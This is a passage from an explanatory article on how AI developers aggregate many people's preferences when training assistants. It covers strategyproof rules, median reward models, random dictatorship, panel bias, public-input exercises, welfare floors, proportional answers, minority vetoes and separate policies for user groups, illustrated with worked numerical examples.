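They also prove that strategyproof training can greatly reduce welfare if preferences are unrestricted. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that a voting rule with at least three possible outcomes that doesn't use chance and lets voters rank the options in any order can be strategyproof only if one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins. Suppose the dictator gets 1 from her favourite answer and almost 1 from her second choice, while everyone else gets nothing from her favourite and 1 from her second choice. The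 rule picks her favourite and achieves only about 1/k of the possible welfare, where k is the number of annotators, or about 1 per cent with 100 annotators. Using chance doesn't improve the worst case. Moulin's rules avoid this problem because single-peakedness excludes many of the rankings that Gibbard and Satterthwaite allow.

### A median of reward models

To get better results, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the assistant's answers independently of the others. Their method has three steps:

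1. Estimate each annotator's weights from her own labels, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight on each feature across annotators.
3. Choose the policy with the highest welfare in the worst case, given the margins of error.

With unlimited data, the margins disappear, and the policy has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. In effect, annotators vote on whether they want more or less of each feature, and nobody can gain by lying. With limited data, estimation errors can sometimes let an annotator gain by lying, but quadrupling the number of labels annotators provide halves the bound on that gain.

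The method needs a lot of labels. The part of the bound on lost welfare that comes from estimation errors grows in proportion to the number of annotators and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels from each. If the developer doubles the panel, each annotator must therefore provide four times as many labels to keep this part the same, which makes eight times as many in total.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the remaining loss disappears as the panel grows, because the median weight approaches the mean. This is true if the weights are distributed symmetrically, but not in general. If 70 per cent of annotators give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 30 per cent give it a weight of 1, the median is −0.1 and the mean is 0.23, however large the panel is. The method then removes a feature that would raise average welfare. It stops annotators from manipulating the result,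 but it is still prone to the same errors as majority rule.

### Voting on each request

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the estimation problem and assume that users report their weights directly. For each request, the assistant chooses between two answers and users vote separately. Extra support for an answer must never make the assistant less likely to give it. They prove that all such rules are strategyproof and follow users' wishes whenever everyone has the same preferences. Lying never helps a user because her total utility is the sum of her utilities from separate requests, and a false vote on any request can only move that decision against her.

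The developer can calculate from a user's weights which answer that user would prefer, so users don't have to vote on millions of requests themselves. The developer can also require different majorities for different requests, for example two-thirds before the assistant adds a warning, as long as these are fixed before the developer sees the users' reports.

One rule of this kind is a random dictatorship, in which the developer draws a user at random for each request and gives the answer that user prefers. If 60 per cent of users prefer the hedged answer, the assistant hedges 60 per cent of the time. Compared with tossing a coin, a majority vote does better if the majority is right and worse if it is wrong. A random dictatorship's gain or loss is 2p − 1 times as large as the majority vote's, where p is the majority's share of users. It is 80 per cent as large when the majority is 90 per cent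 of users, and only 2 per cent as large when the majority is 51 per cent.

A random dictatorship therefore does better than majority rule in the accessibility example, where narrow majorities tend to be wrong. But Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship's distortion has no upper limit, because it usually follows a large majority with weak preferences even when a small minority has very strong ones. They report no such extreme cases in their data on real preferences.

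The paper proves that a single model with some randomness in its answers can give every user the same expected utility as a random dictatorship, or as close to it as the developer likes. The developer therefore doesn't need to keep a separate model for each user.

Ordinary training on pooled labels can amount to a random dictatorship, which makes it strategyproof. This happens if annotators always pick the answer they prefer, each provides the same share of labels on every kind of request, and the training requests match those the assistant will receive. The result differs from the painkiller example because Wojtowicz and colleagues' model gives answers with the probabilities that the fitted reward predicts. Once the developer trains the assistant further to favour the highest-scoring answer, annotators can gain by changing which answer that is.

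### Whose median?

A strategyproof rule stops panel members from gaining by lying, but it doesn't make the panel representative. Suppose 40 per cent of an assistant's users are technical, with ideal levels of caution spread evenly from 0 to 40. The other 60 per cent are everyday users, whose ideal points are spread evenly from 40 to 80. If 70 per cent of the panel is technical, both the median and the mean are too low:

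| | All users | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of technical users | 40% | 70% |
| Median ideal point | 46.7 | 28.6 |
| Mean ideal point | 44 | 32 |

Here the median moves further than the mean, even though it is much harder to manipulate. The difference can be larger still when users fall into two camps. If 55 per cent of users want 70 and 45 per cent want 20, the median is 70 and the mean is 47.5. In a panel with the proportions reversed, the median drops to 20 but the mean only to 42.5.

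Recruiting more people in the same way doesn't correct an unrepresentative panel. The median of a random panel of 1,000 already falls between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of users' ideal points, ranked from least to most cautious, about 95% of the time. But if users who want more caution than the median are half as likely to join as the rest, the panel's median tends towards the 37.5th percentile, whatever the panel's size.

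The developer can correct for known differences by weighting panel members. In the first example, she would count each everyday member 3.5 times as much as each technical one, and the weighted median would return to 46.7. This works only if the everyday users who join the panel are typical of everyday users. If they are unusually confident with technology and want less caution than those who don't join, the weighted median is still too low.

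In preference-based training, annotators who label more answers also have more influence. If a tenth of annotators provide half the labels, they have half the weight in the pooled data. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers already set such weights implicitly when they decide who labels answers.

A newer source of bias arises when developers use language models to predict people's preferences instead of asking them. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that these predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. If developers spend a limited budget for human labels where it most improves average accuracy, they can leave one group's preferences badly predicted, even when the budget could have served every group. The paper's method gives more weight to people whose preferences the models currently predict badly, and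 to any group the developer chooses to prioritise. When people labelled a fifth of the comparisons, the trained assistant recovered 75 to 86 per cent of the accuracy lost by using only AI labels. These training tests used synthetic preferences, so it is less clear how well the method would work with real people.

### Do volunteers care more?

An unrepresentative panel could in principle be an advantage if people who care more are more likely to take part, as John Hart Ely thought they were in elections. In the passage that Manski quotes, Ely adds that people with little at stake are also less likely to try to persuade others.

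Suppose users vote only if their stake, multiplied by the chance that their vote decides the outcome, exceeds the trouble of voting. If that trouble is spread evenly across users from zero upwards, turnout is proportional to stake. In the earlier example, 600 users gain 0.1 each from tables and 400 lose 0.2 each. If everyone votes, tables win by 600 to 400, although they lower total welfare. If turnout is 10 per cent among supporters and 20 per cent among opponents, tables lose by 80 to 60. Each side's votes are then proportional to its total stake, so the vote picks the option with higher welfare.

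Schmitz and Tröger summarise a related result by Tilman Börgers, who compared voluntary and compulsory majority votes in a model where voting is costly. If users' preferences and costs are independent and neither option starts with an advantage, voluntary voting gives higher welfare than compulsory voting, but not the highest possible.

Feedback on AI systems may not follow this pattern, for several reasons. The most serious may be that giving feedback takes more effort for some of the people with most at stake. If the 400 opponents use screen readers and the feedback form takes them three times as much effort, their turnout falls from 20 to about 7 per cent. They then cast about 27 votes, and tables win. Tables would also win if half of the opponents had already stopped using the assistant, because the rest would cast only 40 votes.

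People also give feedback for reasons that have little to do with their stake in a policy. One click among millions almost never changes a policy, so a user may click because an answer annoyed her or because the button was easy to reach. If 5 per cent of users on each side respond out of habit, tables win by 30 to 20, as they would in a compulsory vote. Paid annotators take part for the money, and many may never use the product. They usually work separately, so those who care most have no chance to persuade the others. An organised group can also send in thousands of responses about something that matters little to its members.

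A developer could compare volunteers with a random sample of users paid to respond, asking both groups how much they care. Without such evidence, a random sample is probably safer. Manski notes that a large random sample can approximate a compulsory vote. Such a vote doesn't measure how much users care, but its errors are easier to understand than those of a self-selected panel.

### How developers have asked the public

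In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants in this exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, voted for or against short statements on an online platform and could add their own. The platform grouped participants with similar voting patterns, and the organisers favoured statements with support in every group.

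Their measure multiplied the approval rates of the groups together. With two groups of equal size, a statement approved by 65 per cent of each group scores 0.42, while one approved by 90 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other scores 0.36. Both have 65 per cent approval overall, so they would tie in a simple count. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules, and in 2024 it added a principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its main models.

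OpenAI has used a less formal way of combining answers. It publishes its intended behaviour policy as the Model Spec, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports pilot studies of public views with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports another exercise, in which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices.

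OpenAI compared these rankings with those of one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, which it asked to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models then drafted changes to the Model Spec to reduce the disagreement. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt, so the policy was not set by a majority vote or median of the rankings.

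OpenAI adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. Internal reviewers considered risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. Such risks may justify overruling a panel, but they also meant that wide support for a change was not enough to get it adopted.

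The agreement rate of 80 per cent is hard to interpret as a measure of welfare, because the same rate could arise if every participant disagreed with the Model Spec on a fifth of the prompts or if a fifth of participants disagreed with it on nearly all of them. The second case would be much more worrying if those people had a lot at stake. The study focused on preferences shared across the panel, and OpenAI lists disagreement among participants as a subject for future research.

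The panel was also not a random sample of users. About a third of participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English, which OpenAI acknowledges as a source of selection bias. OpenAI chose the prompts, so participants could influence only the behaviours it asked about. The company did not show them the final proposals, so they could not say whether it had understood them correctly. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of public input.

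## Rules that protect minorities or serve groups separately

Majority rule does most harm to a small, united group with a lot at stake, like the voice-assistant users who stammer. Short, medium and long waits give most users utilities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40, and give the tenth who stammer 0, 0.90 and 1.00. Most other rules treat these users better than a majority vote does, but usually the developer has to know more:

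| Rule | What the developer must know | Wait | Average utility | Utility of users who stammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Which waits users prefer | Short | 0.54 | 0 |
| Highest welfare, with at least 0.5 for everyone | Everyone's utilities on a common scale | Medium | 0.585 | 0.90 |
| Proportional learning | Which waits users prefer | Short 82% of the time, medium 9%, long 9% | 0.537 | 0.17 |
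| Veto in proportion to size | Users' rankings, and which waits they accept | Any of the three | 0.46 to 0.585 | 0 to 1.00 |
| Separate policies | Who stammers, and what each group prefers | Long for users who stammer, short for the rest | 0.64 | 1.00 |

### A floor under everyone's welfare

A developer who can compare users' utilities could maximise the average. Doing so selects the medium wait here, but it wouldn't protect a smaller group. If only 2 per cent of users stammered, the short wait would have the highest average utility, 0.588 compared with 0.557 for the medium wait, and the users who stammer would still get a utility of 0.

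Wojtowicz and colleagues add a cap on harm. The developer picks the policy with the highest average utility among those that give every user at least a set minimum, or floor:

maximise w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, subject to uᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every user i.

Here uᵢ is the utility user i gets from the policy, wᵢ is her ordinary weight and bᵢ is her floor. The developer can also set a floor for a group's average utility, but this wouldn't protect a member whose needs differ from the rest of the group's.

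Suppose 2 per cent of users stammer, the floor is 0.45, and the assistant can vary its wait. The best policy then uses the short wait half the time and the medium wait the other half. Users who stammer get exactly 0.45, and average utility falls from 0.588 to about 0.573.

The paper proves that the developer could reach the same policy without floors by giving more weight to the users who would otherwise fall below them. In the example, she would have to raise the group's total weight from 0.02 to about 0.054. At that weight, the group's gain of 0.9 from a medium wait exactly balances everyone else's loss. The extra weight, 0.034, is also the rate at which raising the floor lowers average utility, so each increase of 0.1 in the floor lowers average utility by 0.0034.

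A floor is useless if no policy can meet it. The highest floor that works for everybody in this example is about 0.568, which requires choosing the medium wait 63 per cent of the time. A developer who chooses that floor is following maximin. A much weaker floor, which some policy can always meet, is the utility a user would get if the assistant chose between answers at random.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors using preferences about AI responses, estimated from the choices of 2,387 people. Maximising average utility, standard training and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than random choice would have. Floors prevented this, but higher floors reduced average welfare more. Most of this loss came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet.

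That trade-off may be worthwhile if those people really would lose a lot. But the researchers had only about 57 comparisons from each person, and their fitted utilities predicted about 75 per cent of the choices held back for testing. An error in estimating one person's utilities could change the policy for everyone. People could also gain by exaggerating their losses, since anyone who seems to fall below the floor gets extra weight.

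The paper also covers kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems, in which people choose whom a vehicle should spare. The figures for all four kinds of decision are for random dictatorship, not for floors. Random dictatorship protects minorities in a cruder way, by letting each person decide an equal share of cases:

| Decision | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
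|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| AI responses | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss is a share of the best policy's gain over random choice. It is smallest for kidney allocation, where people mostly agree on what should count in a patient's favour but differ over how much it should count. In trolley problems, people often want opposite things, so a randomly drawn person is more likely to make a choice that lowers average welfare.

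### Answers in proportion to support

A developer who doesn't know people's utilities can still give each group a share of the answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a case in which slightly more than half of annotators prefer one answer and the rest prefer another. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, standard training and Nash learning always give the first answer, and they switch completely to the second if a few annotators change their minds. A proportional policy would give each answer about half the time.

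With two answers, each answer's share of the labels is also its share of supporters. When there are more, comparisons give only an upper limit on the share of people who rank each answer first. Anyone who ranks an answer first will pick it in every comparison that includes it, so the limit is the share who pick it in the comparison where it does worst. Kim and colleagues give each answer a probability proportional to this limit.

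For the voice assistant, the short wait wins 90 per cent of its comparisons with either alternative. The medium wait wins 10 per cent against the short one, and the long wait wins 10 per cent against either. The limits are therefore 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 1.1, gives probabilities of about 82, 9 and 9 per cent. Nobody ranks the medium wait first, but the comparisons would look the same if a tenth of users did.

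This method needs no group labels or measure of intensity, but for the same reason it does little for users who stammer. They are a tenth of users, so they get roughly a tenth of the influence, however much they have at stake. Average utility is slightly lower than under majority rule, because the assistant sometimes uses the long wait, which is the worst of the three on average.

Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing the Condorcet winner. If 51 per cent of users rank one answer first, that answer is the Condorcet winner, and choosing it every time means the other 49 per cent never get their first choice. Kim and colleagues' method has a setting that moves the policy gradually from one principle to the other.

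They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Under the most proportional setting, the worst-treated film still got, on average, 49 per cent of the probability that its supporters' numbers would justify. Standard training and Nash learning gave no chance to some films that had supporters. But people preferred the proportional policy's choice to a random film only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for standard training and 77 per cent for Nash learning.

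The method did less well when the researchers trained a small language model to name a favourite colour for 1,000 simulated people. Even under the most proportional setting, the colour that fell furthest short got only 9 per cent of its fair share. With m possible answers, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee each one more than 2/m of its fair share, which is a fifth when there are ten answers.

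### A veto in proportion to size

A minority may care less about getting its favourite answer than about avoiding its worst ones. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study what they call collective consent. Their question is which options a society should permit, leaving the choice among the permitted options for later. Each user ranks the options and says which ones she accepts. A group that makes up a share s of users can block an option if

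- every member finds it unacceptable, and
- every member prefers the same options to it, and these make up more than 1 − s of all options.

Suppose the original five users are choosing among the eleven caution settings from 0 to 10, and each prefers settings closer to her ideal point and accepts any setting within three steps of it. The parent, at 7, and the administrator, at 9, make up 40 per cent of the users, so they can block a setting if they both prefer more than 60 per cent of the settings to it. They both prefer each of the seven settings above 3 to 3 itself. Those seven are 64 per cent of the settings, so the pair can block 3, and they can block anything lower for the same reason. Likewise, the novelist, at 1, and the nurse, at 2, can block 7 and everything above it. No group can block 4, 5 or 6.

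Three of the five users accept a setting of 3, and three accept 7, so a rule that permitted everything a majority accepts would allow both. The veto limits the developer to the three middle settings. She could still choose among them by majority vote, which would select 4.

Hervé Moulin showed in 1981 that a veto in proportion to size is the strongest that every group can have without the risk that together they rule out every option. Dong and colleagues add the condition about acceptance because Moulin's original version can exclude options that almost everyone accepts and keep one that nobody accepts.

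The veto doesn't help the users who stammer when there are only three waits. They make up a tenth of users, so to block the short wait they would have to prefer more than 90 per cent of the options to it, but they prefer only two of the three. If the developer allowed any wait from 0 to 2 seconds, and longer waits always suited them better, these users could block waits under 0.2 seconds. If she extended the range to 10 seconds, they could block everything under 1 second. The strength of the veto therefore depends on which options she lists, much as Borda scores depend on which answers are in the sample.

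It doesn't depend on how much the group cares. Suppose the parent and the administrator lose only 0.01 for each step from their ideal points, while the other three users lose 1. A setting of 2 would give the lowest average loss, 0.62. The parent and the administrator can block it anyway, and the best setting left is 4, with an average loss of 1.02. (A majority vote over the whole scale would also have picked 4, so here the veto costs nothing compared with majority rule.)

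Dong and colleagues want a permitted option to satisfy two other principles: enough people should accept it, and no other option should be decisively better. They propose a version of the veto that makes widely accepted options harder to block, combined with a test that removes clearly inferior ones. They ran experiments on five datasets, including political elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral decisions. On every dataset, the rules that can violate one of the principles in theory did so in practice. So majorities do override cohesive minorities in real data, but we can't tell from this whether a veto would raise or lower average welfare.

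### Separate policies

All these rules set one policy for everybody, and sometimes no single policy is good for everybody. Suppose half of users want answers in bullet points and half want prose, and each user gets a utility of 1 from her favourite and 0 from the other. If the assistant uses bullet points with probability q, users who want bullet points get q on average and users who want prose get 1 − q, so average utility is 1/2 whatever q is. If the assistant gives each group its favourite, average utility is 1.

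Brodkey and colleagues use this example to motivate groupwise learning, which lets the assistant respond differently to different groups of users. The developer names the groups in advance and must know which ones each user belongs to, for instance from account settings. If the groups didn't overlap, the developer could train a separate policy for each. But a user may be an older person, a coffee expert and a parent at once, and ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,023 combinations, many with hardly any users.

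The method instead keeps one policy and one weight for each group. It gives each user a weighted mixture of her groups' policies. After she compares two answers, the method updates the policies and weights of all her groups. The final policy averages the mixtures from every round of training.

With enough data, every named group is guaranteed at least 39 per cent of what the best single policy for that group would provide when β is 5. Nash learning gives this guarantee only to the population as a whole. If a group's members share a favourite answer, and the limit on drift allows the assistant to give it every time, the guarantee rises to 100 per cent. Adding more groups requires little extra data, but a group half as large needs about twice as many users in the whole sample for the same accuracy.

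The researchers tested the method on the coffee ratings mentioned earlier, with one simulated comparison from each of 3,369 people. They looked at everyone together and at five groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For the group it served worst, groupwise learning had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

However, an untrained policy that picked a coffee at random had a worst-group distortion of 1.12. Much of the improvement over Nash learning therefore came from avoiding the harm Nash learning had done to several groups, whose welfare it lowered even as it raised the population's average. The researchers also chose the groups by judgment after looking at some of the data, so the method might perform worse with groups chosen without seeing the data.

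In a second test, a language model played people with different backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Groupwise learning had a worst-group distortion of 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and random choice 1.74. Random choice did badly partly because two of the explanations were wrong.

### Where separate policies don't help

Groups are useful only if they help to predict what people want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if a user's groups reveal nothing about her preferences, no method can improve on the worst-case guarantee for a single policy. A developer might know every user's age but not which users stammer, and some won't want to disclose that they do.

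Separate policies can also lower welfare when one user's choice affects others. Suppose 30 per cent of users want an assistant to write bulk sales emails and would each gain 0.5 in utility, but the emails would fill everybody's inbox and lower every user's utility by 0.2. If each user gets the policy she wants, average utility changes by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.05. A shared ban would be better, because users who dislike the emails still receive them even if their own assistants don't write any. In kidney allocation, separate policies aren't even possible, because a hospital can't give the same kidney to two patients when people disagree about who should have it.

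For behaviours that affect only the user, a developer who can't tell groups apart can offer a shortlist and let people choose. Majority rule can produce a good shortlist even when it is a poor way to pick a single policy, as in the voice-assistant example. There, a majority ranks the short wait first, the medium wait second and the long wait third. If the assistant offers the top two as settings, most users pick the short wait and those who stammer pick the medium one. Average utility is then 0.63, almost as high as the 0.64 from separate policies.

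People don't always choose well from a list, though. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that narrows the options for users who sometimes misjudge what they like. In one example, a driver mistakes her second-best route for her best one 10 per cent of the time, but never confuses her best route with her third. She does better if the algorithm offers only the first and third routes than if it offers all three, even though she prefers the second route to the third.

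The paper finds that an algorithm never needs to randomise its shortlist to maximise average utility, although finding the best shortlist is computationally hard in general. Some populations do require a random shortlist if every type of user is to do better than she would alone, because any fixed shortlist would leave out what certain users need.

### A direct test of majority labels

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how much it matters when developers reduce raters' judgments to a majority label. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender. An average of about three people rated each response for toxicity on a five-point scale, and they usually disagreed. The researchers then prepared the ratings in five ways, and used direct preference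 optimisation to train seven language models on each version:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than training on the majority label. The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But training on the average rating, which also removes the disagreement, worked almost as well. This suggests that majority labels do worse mainly because they don't reflect how strongly the dissenters feel. If two raters find a response harmless and a third finds it extremely toxic, the third rater changes the average but not the majority label. Averaging also leaves only one rating per response, so the amount of training data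 probably isn't the main explanation.

The study measured toxicity rather than welfare, and users wouldn't necessarily like the least toxic model best. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity and agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time. The prompts were all on one subject, and the responses came from a single model without safety filters. Each response had about three raters, so a "majority" was often just two people.

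### The case for majority rule

The best argument for majority rule is that errors in the alternatives can be harder to see. To set a floor, a developer has to estimate each person's utilities and put them on a common scale, whereas a majority vote requires only that people can say which option they prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted utilities to people's choices in trolley problems, and these predicted only 60 per cent of the choices held back for testing, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

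Somebody also has to set the floors, name the groups or decide what counts as a separate option. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that such choices "concentrate power in whoever sets them". A developer who holds a vote still decides who votes and on what, but anyone can check the count, and every vote has equal weight. The floor of 0.45 gave a user who stammers 2.7 times her ordinary weight. There was a good reason for the increase, but other users would have to trust the developer's estimate of how much she stood to lose.

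Equal votes also have a formal defence. Dong and colleagues consider rules that treat all users alike, treat equivalent options alike, never penalise an option for gaining acceptance, and judge each option without regard to the others. They prove that the only rules meeting all four conditions are those that permit an option when at least a fixed share of users accept it. A majority requirement sets that share at one half. A rule that gives minorities a veto must therefore break one of the conditions, and Dong and colleagues drop the requirement to judge each option separately.

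The four kinds of decision that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied also provide some evidence that majorities are usually right about welfare. On kidney allocation, if every choice had mattered equally and the majority had always been right, random dictatorship would have kept 66 per cent of the achievable gain, the same as the average gap between majority and minority. It actually kept 84 per cent, which is possible only if majorities tended to be larger on the choices that mattered more for average welfare. The choices on which the majority was wrong can have accounted for at most 16 per cent of the welfare at stake.

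The pattern is the same for the other three kinds of decision, but the limits are looser, at 26 per cent for AI responses, 31 per cent for food donations and 42 per cent for trolley problems. The food data came from only 19 people. These figures are totals over many choices, so they could include a few choices on which a small group loses heavily.
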